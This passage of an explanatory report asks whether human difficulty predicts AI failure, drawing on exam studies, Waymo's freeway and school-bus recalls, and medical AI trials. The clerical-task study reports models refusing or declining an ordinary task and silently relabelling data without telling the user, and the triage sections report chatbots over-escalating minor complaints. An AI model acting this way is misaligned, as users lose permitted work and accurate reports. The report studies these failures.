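Exams show the opposite of the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, covers questions from four exams that students had already taken. The researchers asked 21 models to estimate each question's difficulty. They also had the models answer the questions, to find out which were hard for models.

| Exam | Correlation between human and machine difficulty | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models got right | Easiest third for people: share that most models got wrong |
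|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations between human difficulty and model errors are weak, but there were hardly any easy questions that most of the models got wrong. On the medical exam, the correlation is low partly because nearly all the models got most of the questions right, including those that medical students found hardest. A weak correlation can therefore result from high accuracy, since a model that rarely fails makes few errors for human difficulty to predict.

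This does not prove that a given model will reliably answer easy exam questions correctly. GPT-5 got between 2% and 8% of each exam wrong, and a single model can miss an easy question that most others answer correctly. Exam questions are also neat and self-contained, and similar ones are common in textbooks and practice papers that models may have trained on.

The models' difficulty estimates would be little help to an owner trying to find the remaining errors. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%. The models were estimating difficulty for students and could see the correct answer, so this did not directly test whether they can predict their own mistakes. Asking a second model may not help much either, because the stronger models tended to agree with one another more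 than with the students' results.

Gaps on tasks that people find easy can also close quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so those puzzles are no longer an example of something people can do and AI can't. But a perfect score on one kind of easy task doesn't show that AI is reliable on others. Kelly and colleagues could still collect hundreds of elementary questions that leading models answered inconsistently, and developers can target a well-known benchmark in a way they can't target a random office chore.

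### How a strong correlation can hide unsafe easy tasks

Errors can rise with human difficulty even when no task is safe from error, as with the invented system B described earlier. Two separate causes of failure would produce this pattern. The first becomes more likely as tasks get longer, because more steps give an agent more chances to go wrong. The second is some feature that has little to do with length or human effort, such as a button that moves or a pattern that was rare in training. Suppose 8% of tasks of every length contain a feature that always makes the agent fail, and on the rest its chance of success halves with every 4 hours of human work. A better agent fails on the same 8%, but on the rest its chance of success halves only every 40 hours.

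| Time a person needs | Errors, first agent | Errors, better agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11% | 8% |
| 4 hours | 54% | 14% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 30% |

Task length predicts errors well for both agents, but neither agent's error rate falls below 8%, even on the shortest tasks. The better agent's gains are almost entirely on long tasks, much as GPT-4's were on hard questions. Its developer could keep improving it this way for years without creating a safe region. To create one, the developer would have to find and fix the features that cause the 8% error rate.

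Running the same task several times can help separate the two causes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that repeated runs can distinguish a risk that changes during a task from differences between tasks, which a time-horizon curve can't do. If an agent fails the same ten-minute task every time, the task probably contains something it can't handle, and the owner can look for that feature and avoid giving the agent similar tasks. If it fails a different task in every batch, avoiding particular kinds of task won't help, and the owner has to check the work or accept the errors.

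## Driving: freeways, road works and flooded streets

A wrong guess about which driving tasks are easy for a machine can kill someone. A fleet of driverless cars runs the same software through the same places many times a day, so several cars may make the same mistake in a situation the software can't handle. This happened on American freeways in 2026 with cars from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

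### Why freeways look easier

Most drivers would probably call a freeway easier than a city street. In *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) points out that a car on a freeway mainly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance, and is unlikely to meet pedestrians, cyclists or complicated intersections. Lee says this is why many self-driving projects, including Tesla's, tried freeways first. Some governments have also opened motorways to automated cars before other roads. This is only indirect evidence of what the public thinks, and a nervous learner might find the city street easier.

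Crash records support the usual ranking of freeways as easier than surface streets, at least per mile. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares human drivers across the 50 most populous US urban areas and finds that their fatal crash rate is 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. The gap is large, given that a crash at freeway speed is more likely to kill.

The risk of a fatal crash is about the same on freeways and streets when measured per hour instead of per mile. A driver who averages 60 mph on freeways and 25 mph on streets covers 2.4 times as many miles in an hour on the freeway, which would roughly offset the freeway's lower risk per mile. Freeways may feel easy partly because each mile goes by quickly.

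### Why the order can change without a driver

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told reporters in November 2025 that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". According to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars*, he meant full autonomy at scale, with no human driver as a backup.

One reason is speed. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs this distance to stop:

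vt + v² / 2a

The second term grows with the square of the speed. The figures below assume that hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, and that a computer reacts in 0.5 seconds and a person in 1.5 seconds.

| Speed | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 50 m |
| 65 mph | 75 m | 104 m |

The computer keeps its advantage at every speed, but at 65 mph it has to recognise an obstacle about five times farther away than at 25 mph. A traffic cone at the longer distance covers roughly one twenty-fifth as much of the camera's image as it would at the shorter one. The newsletter article *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* notes that a system must also plan farther ahead and react more quickly at higher speeds.

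A car that fails to recognize what is around it also has fewer safe options on a freeway. On a city street it can usually pull over, or even stop where it is, and wait for a remote worker to help. Engineers call this safe fallback state a minimal risk condition. On a freeway there may be no shoulder to pull onto, especially in a work zone, and a car that stops in its lane is in the path of traffic doing 65 mph. So an error that would annoy other drivers in the city can be dangerous on a freeway.

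The third difficulty is that almost nothing happens on most freeway miles. These invented figures show how a road can be easier on nearly every mile and still produce more failures:

| Per million miles | City streets | Freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary miles | 2 | 0.1 |
| Unusual situations | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the car handles badly | 0.2% | 5% |
| Failures in unusual situations | 2 | 5 |
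| All failures | 4 | 5.1 |

The car handles a larger share of unusual freeway situations badly because its engineers get only a tenth as many examples per mile to learn from, and it has less time to react and nowhere to stop. A passenger who took 20-mile freeway trips would hardly notice, because they would meet an unusual situation about once in 500 trips and would otherwise see the car drive almost perfectly.

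If a human supervisor takes over whenever something unusual happens, the car fails 2 times per million miles in the city and 0.1 times on the freeway, so the freeway looks 20 times easier. Without the supervisor, the freeway is slightly harder. The engineers who began on freeways in early projects and those who later found freeways difficult could therefore both have been right, because the early projects had a person behind the wheel.

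It also takes longer to prove that a driverless car is safe on a freeway. People have fewer fatal crashes per mile there, and showing that the car matches a rate 2.3 times lower takes about 2.3 times as many miles. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the time of its 2026 analysis, and said that fatal crashes were still too rare for a direct comparison on any kind of road.

### Waymo's first year on freeways

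By 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project, its cars could already drive on freeways under an employee's supervision, according to Lee. But Waymo went against the popular ranking by opening its driverless taxi service on ordinary streets and keeping paying passengers off freeways for years.

Avoiding freeways put Waymo's taxi service at a disadvantage. Lee describes a 2023 race in the Phoenix area in which a Tesla took Interstate 10 and finished a 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes. The Waymo, which had to avoid the freeway, took nearly 55 minutes. If Waymo had added road types in order of customer demand, it would have added freeways much earlier.

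The delay may have had as much to do with stakes as with difficulty. Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs an intelligent systems laboratory at Stanford, said in IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* that errors can have worse consequences at freeway speeds, and that an early accident could hold back the whole technology. A company that thought freeways and slower roads were equally difficult would still have good reason to leave freeways until later.

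Waymo began driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix in January 2024. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) said that years of supervised freeway driving had taught its cars to handle everyday scenarios and had informed its approach to rare events. Employees and their guests rode for over a year before the public could, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Public rides began in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. By then, Waymo had "millions of miles" of freeway experience, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*.

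Waymo's trouble with road works started in April 2026. The main record is the company's recall filing, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

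That makes 13 entries, although the filing also mentions "other events" without describing them. According to SFist (2026), a passenger who posted a video of one freeway ride wrote that the car had gone through cones and accelerated past construction trucks while police chased it. SFist also reported that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began, so the software may not have been solely responsible.

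Waymo stopped freeway service on 19 May and filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. Waymo owns all its cars, so the recall meant updating their software. According to the filing, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the road works, or both. The filing doesn't give the number of cars that made each mistake.

A person approaching a lane closure sees at once that cars shouldn't cross the row of cones. A car could easily fit between two cones, so a driver who considered only physical obstacles might conclude that the lane was open. The driver has to understand that somebody put the cones there to keep cars out, and that people may be working on the other side.

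Waymo said at the time that its cars safely drove through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have done so about 380,000 times between 11 April and 18 May, so 13 bad entries would mean roughly one failure per 29,000 trips through a zone. However, the 10,000 may include city streets, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the period. If most of those zones were in cities, the failure rate on freeways must have been higher.

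The failures also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 on two days. If each car's mistakes had been independent of the others', the chance of seven on any one day in that period would have been less than one in 100,000. The cars shared their software and presumably met similar layouts of cones. When a human driver misreads a closure, the drivers who follow usually read it correctly, but the next Waymo may repeat the mistake. Shared software also makes repair faster. Waymo started installing the fix on 16 June and had it on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

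The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one. According to the filing, Waymo first returned to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides resumed only on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Waymo said its return would include areas with construction, according to Gizmodo.

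On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In a traffic break, officers weave across all the lanes to slow the vehicles behind them. A driver who has never heard of the practice will still work out that the officer wants everyone to stay back.

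California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways starting 11 November, one day short of a year after the company announced public freeway rides. A spokesperson told KQED that the department considered the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

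Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, including in states where the DMV has no authority. It had been offering them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). It continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. By early December there were no reports that driverless freeway rides had resumed.

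The failures in April and May differed. The Phoenix cars missed signs at closed ramps, and the Bay Area cars drove between cones. Nobody has published an equally detailed account of the November entries, so they could be a third kind of failure or a repeat of the second. It is also unclear whether the summer update made entries rarer. Three cars on one day are fewer than seven, but nobody has published how many closures the fleet passed in each period.

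Before the public launch, Waymo showed reporters videos of its cars coping with hydroplaning vehicles, flooding and animals running across the road, and one of its engineers said the company had made sure the system could handle all these cases. These are rare events that would frighten a human driver. The cars later failed at cones and closure signs, which hardly anyone would consider extraordinary hazards. Press videos don't show a company's whole test programme, though, and a fleet that passes thousands of work zones a day has had plenty of practice with cones.

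If intuitions about difficulty misled anyone at Waymo, it was probably about particular situations rather than the order in which to open roads. Even that is a guess, because the recall filing describes what the software did but not what its developers had expected.

### Flooded roads and school buses

Two other Waymo recalls concern ordinary roads. In both, the car detected the hazard and then did the wrong thing.

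On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A cautious driver who couldn't tell how deep the water was would stop. Slowing down is sensible for puddles and most slippery roads, but it doesn't help much if the water can carry the car away.

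People also drive into flooded streets, and some drown in their cars. The flooding is easy to recognise, but drivers who are in a hurry or know the road may take the risk anyway. The Waymo made a similar mistake for a different reason.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy was to use weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The filing describes this as an interim measure while Waymo developed a final one. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas, SFist reported.

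The flood also shows how success in one place can raise expectations in another. A viewer of Waymo's freeway videos would probably have assumed that a car able to handle flooding at freeway speed could also handle it at 40 mph. That would be a reasonable guess about a human driver, but the videos did not show how the system would behave in a different depth of water on a different road.

The school bus failures are stranger. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some Waymo cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. This feature could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car would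 then move off.

Anyone who has passed a driving test knows that cars should stay still around a bus with its stop arm out. The software had both relevant rules, to stay still for the lights and to avoid obstructing a bus, and applied the wrong one. The work-zone filing attributes that failure to a similar problem, the priority given to other freeway hazards. Better cameras would help little in such cases, because the difficulty is in deciding which of several correctly detected things matters most.

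The feature for clearing the way had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations for such cases between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo fixed the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The behaviour caused no collisions.

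Between July and September, a change elsewhere in Waymo's software made stopping for a school bus harder for its fleet, though the task was no harder for human drivers. A parent who had watched dozens of Waymos stop correctly over the summer would have had good evidence only about the earlier software, which was no longer on the road. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, generally through impatience or inattention. The fair comparison is between their failure rate and Waymo's.

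### Crash rates by condition

The failure rates of human and automated drivers are easiest to compare for crashes, because people report many of them to the police. In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding published one of the first comparisons by condition in *Nature Communications*. They matched crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven ones, using records of 2,100 vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving systems generally did better than human-driven vehicles in similar situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

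The result became a popular example of machines struggling with conditions that people manage, but the method provides only weak evidence for that. The researchers had crash records but no matching count of miles driven. Suppose that automated cars and people crash equally often per mile in any light, but automated cars do 20% of their driving at dawn or dusk and people do 5%. The odds that a recorded crash happened at dawn or dusk would then be 4.75 times as high for automated cars, despite no difference in safety. The vehicles in the study are also several software generations old, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

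Waymo's 2026 study of time and place is better on this point because it estimates how much people drive at each hour. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. Waymo attributes the higher rates to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Software doesn't drink or get tired, and Waymo's cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with its own laser light, so it works in the dark.

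Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had lower crash rates than human drivers in every time window. The company estimates that human drivers in the same places at the same times would have had 359 more crashes with injuries, 189 of them (53%) between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Keeping driverless cars off the road at night because night driving is hard would therefore have prevented more than half of that reduction in injury crashes. Waymo conducted the study itself, though a journal accepted it after peer review.

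The kinds of crash differ too. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the number of crashes in which an airbag went off with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The figures below date from early 2026 and include crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from people | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 155 | 8 | −95% |
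| Front of one car into rear of another | 35 | 21 | −41% |
| One vehicle only | 33 | 0 | −100% |
| Side to side | 15 | 1 | −93% |

Intersections are a large part of why city streets look harder than freeways, and Waymo's cars do extremely well at them. Their smallest advantage in the table is in rear-end crashes, although keeping a distance from the car in front is about the simplest thing a driver does. This is probably because other drivers run into the back of Waymos, which the software can do little to prevent. The table doesn't separate those crashes from ones where a Waymo hits the car in front, so it can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse at keeping their distance than at crossing intersections.

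### The overall record and what it leaves out

Waymo says its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. It reports reductions of 95% for crashes with serious injuries or worse and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

These differences are very large, and a few strange errors don't cancel them. But the record contains little evidence about freeways. Public freeway rides ran for only about six months of the period, in a few cities, so most of the miles were presumably on surface streets. Crash figures also leave out cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anyone. Waymo said the November incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they don't add to its crash rate.

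The lack of injuries isn't very reassuring either. Even if each such entry had a 50% chance of ending in a collision, three in a row would pass without one an eighth of the time. The danger had not yet shown up in the crash statistics, so the DMV had to judge it by looking at the errors themselves.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions that may differ from today's. The school bus release was clearly a change for the worse. But if most updates are improvements, the older miles make the current system look worse than it is. The journalist David Zipper (2026) went further than Reimer, answering the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". With serious-injury crashes down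 by 95%, that is hard to accept for the streets Waymo has driven most, but it is fair for freeways.

Reimer thinks matching human drivers won't be enough, and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. Reimer also told Sataua that people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits, and Anthis and colleagues suggested something similar about their diagram tool. Telling Waymo passengers that the car sometimes misreads lane closures on freeways would be more useful than giving them any average.

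Under the restriction, Waymo still runs more than half a million rides a week on city streets, with their cyclists and four-way intersections, but its driverless cars stay off the roads that many drivers find easiest. Whether they should stay off depends on how often a Waymo enters a closed lane for every closure it passes, compared with how often people do, and the crash data don't include that comparison.

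## Medicine: exams, diagnosis and routine work

### Hard cases and typical ones

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal *Science* in which an AI system and a group of doctors worked through the same simulated patients. Some were very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and others were more typical of an emergency department. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the share of correct diagnoses:

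| | Hard published cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors | 36% (22% without reference works) | 47% |

Doctors were less accurate on the harder set but the AI was not, so it would have been wrong to expect the AI's accuracy to fall with theirs.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. Each of the 304 published cases starts with two or three sentences, such as a note that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and low oxygen. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or give one final diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file doesn't mention a requested test, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that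 the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis as correct if it would lead to much the same treatment as the right one.

Microsoft's system has one language model play five doctors, who keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, OpenAI's o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The five-doctor version asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

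The two sets of cases differ in more than difficulty, so the comparison isn't a clean test of whether the AI finds the same cases hard as doctors do. Published cases have confirmed diagnoses. The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). Records from a busy department may list a vague or mistaken diagnosis, which would lower both the AI's and the doctors' scores. If nobody could have reached the listed diagnosis in 15% of the emergency cases, the AI would have been right on 94% of the rest and the doctors on 55%. The AI's accuracy would then fall by 11 points on the harder set and the doctors' by 19, so difficulty for doctors would predict the AI's errors after all.

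The hard cases cover all of medicine, and the doctors were generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. A language model is trained on text from every specialty, so what makes these cases hard for a family doctor may not make them hard for the model. Some of the published cases might also have been in its training data. Nori and colleagues checked for this with the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after the tested models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them. The 2026 results include newer models, which could have been trained on later cases.

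Neither set of cases is easy for people. Doctors got more than half of even the "typical" ones wrong. Nori and colleagues note that none of the published cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the study can't show whether the AI is safe on colds and sprains, or how often it would diagnose a serious disease in a patient who doesn't have one.

The AI's lead was smaller in another 2026 study, by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 55%. The studies used different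 models and marking schemes, so the gap of 12 points instead of 33 may have nothing to do with how hard the patients were to diagnose.

### Exam questions and clerical work

How difficult a medical task is for people is not a good guide to how difficult it is for a model. Diagnosis is generally considered harder than paperwork, but a model that can answer specialists' exam questions may still have trouble filling in a table.

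Models now make so few errors on exams that researchers can look at each one. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested the models on 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models got 97.7% right and made no errors on 88 of the questions. Half the questions were new, and the models did about as well on those as on published ones, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

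Two questions accounted for 10 of the 23 errors. One asked for the smallest human chromosome, which anyone could look up. Scientists numbered the chromosomes roughly by size, so 22 ought to be the smallest, but chromosome 21 turned out to be smaller. The other question is hard for most people. A woman whose mother carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too, but has three healthy sons. If she is a carrier, each son had a 1/2 chance of being healthy, so the chance of three healthy sons was 1/8. The probability that she is a carrier is therefore

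(1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Five of the ten attempts at each question failed, and the models that failed always chose the same wrong answer. Asking a second model would often have confirmed the mistake. The sample of errors is small, and Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues didn't give the questions to people, but one of the two worst questions was a plain question of fact.

Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, said that AI can now get every question right on tests like these, but that no patient had ever arrived with a neat summary (*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Clerical work has a similar problem. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to make a table listing eight things about each question in a 60-question exam on hormone disorders, such as its type,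 score, chapter and topic. The models didn't have to answer the questions. Each model did this three times through its ordinary website, and a question counted as correct only if all eight entries matched the key.

| Model | Questions fully right, average of three runs | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | None |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.7% | Refused the file in one run |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.3% | Declined the task in two runs |
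| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 25.6% | Shortened or reworded the topics |
| Qwen 3.7 | 6.1% | Returned only the first few questions |

Five models scored above 90% and seven below 70%. GLM and Gemini made no mistakes in the runs they completed, so a hospital that tried either one once might have seen a table with no errors. On one question, four models replaced the examiner's label for the type of thinking required with their own, without telling the user.

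ChatGPT's results fit the idea that machines can do the expert's job but not the clerk's. An earlier version, GPT-5.2, got 99% of the genetics questions right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a counterexample because it did both jobs well. The marking was also strict, and a human reader might have accepted some of the topics ChatGPT shortened. Other failures occurred because the websites cut a run off or timed out. The user still has to redo the table in those cases, but they are little evidence of which tasks are difficult for the models.

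In medical coding, hospitals translate each diagnosis and procedure into a standard code for billing and statistics. The hard part is usually working out what the notes mean. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024) removed that part by giving models the official description of a code and asking for the code. A clerk with the code book would get nearly all of these right. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave the exact code for 33.9% of diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the current American system. It often produced codes that looked plausible but were wrong or didn't exist.

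The models were trying to recall tens of thousands of nearly arbitrary codes from memory, which no human coder attempts. In *Assessing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Klang and colleagues (2025) let models look up similar past cases before choosing a code for each of 500 emergency visits. Reviewers often preferred the models' codes to the doctors', and even small models did well. Much of AI's apparent weakness at this task disappeared once the models had something to consult, as a clerk has a code book.

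### Obvious emergencies and borderline ones

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. That month Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Three doctors had agreed on the right advice using clinical guidelines. The results for cases with one right answer were as follows:

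| Right advice | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department: asthma attack, diabetic ketoacidosis | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| Go to the emergency department: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | 100% | 0% | – |

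News reports focused on the 51.6% failure rate, including Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. That rate covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health directed the patient to hospital in all 128 replies about the classic emergencies.

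Ramaswamy told Digital Health that the system struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious". Most people would expect a machine to struggle there, and a junior doctor might too. In the asthma case, the patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. But one version of the case included a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which, combined with the other results, meant the patient's breathing was starting to fail. Adding test results didn't reliably help. For diabetes, the advice wasn't urgent enough in 5 of the 16 replies given with test results, and in none of the 16 given without them.

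The minor complaints don't fit the same expectation. For a young adult with bleeding from haemorrhoids, 31 of the 32 replies were too urgent. Across the four stay-at-home cases, the advice was too urgent 95.3% of the time when the message contained only symptoms and history. That fell to 34.4% when the message also contained measurements such as blood tests, which people asking about a sore throat rarely have to hand.

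These errors may reflect caution more than inability. A developer might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, because a missed emergency can kill while an unnecessary clinic visit wastes an afternoon. Chatbots also tend to overestimate urgency in psychiatric cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 invented cases with four levels of urgency. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by one level. They correctly rated only 19.6% of the cases that needed an appointment within a week. Of their 786 errors, 97.1% were overestimates.

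The missed psychiatric emergencies resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often recognised that someone was deteriorating badly, but recommended care within a day or two because the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent. They reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so their stated confidence gave no warning of the mistakes. Some cases were debatable, though, as two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

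A triage chatbot can make most of its errors on easy cases even though most of the danger is in hard ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, including 700 with minor complaints and 20 with emergencies. If the chatbot treats 65% of the minor complaints as too urgent and misses 5% of the emergencies, it makes 455 needless referrals and one potentially fatal mistake. Checking the cases that look hard would be the right way to prevent deaths, but it would not reduce the needless referrals that crowd waiting rooms.

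### How the answer's format changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argued that part of ChatGPT Health's failure rate came from the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues had made it choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four emergency write-ups, two for asthma and two for diabetes, to six other models in different formats:

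| Format | Emergencies rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer with a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer with a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because in every one of those replies the model told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so these replies were counted as "within 24–48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told the patient to go to hospital if a particular symptom or other sign was present. A doctor on the telephone would do much the same, but such conditional advice earns no credit in a test with a single message.

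The format had the opposite effect on an asthma case that the researchers wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it answered in its own words, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. Two other models showed nearly as large a gap, while both Claude models were right every time in either format. Hardly any doctor who would tell a patient to go to hospital would then tick the box for seeing someone tomorrow, but some models can give the right advice in their own words and still choose the wrong option.

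These results weaken the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but they don't show that it is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, and four write-ups of two conditions are very little evidence. The finding that models handle textbook emergencies well is based on more conditions, and the replication doesn't contradict it.

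### When patients do the asking

In all these tests, the researchers wrote the message and included all the relevant information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) left this to the participants, 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, and each participant had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

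| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The conversations suggest this was partly because many users left out important details, as patients do, which a doctor would have asked for. The models also tended to mention several conditions, and users didn't know which to take seriously. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and received opposite advice.

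The models alone were much better at naming the disease than at choosing the level of care. Most people would probably expect the reverse, because diagnosis sounds like a doctor's job and deciding whether to call an ambulance sounds like common sense. Choosing the level of care may be harder than it sounds, because the right choice often depends on details of the particular patient and guidelines differ on it.

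All three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a hospital or health service that judged them by the 94.9% would have expected far too much. Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do. The relevant difficulty is the difficulty of the whole task, which includes getting the facts from a worried person who doesn't know which ones matter.

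### What radiologists and networks see

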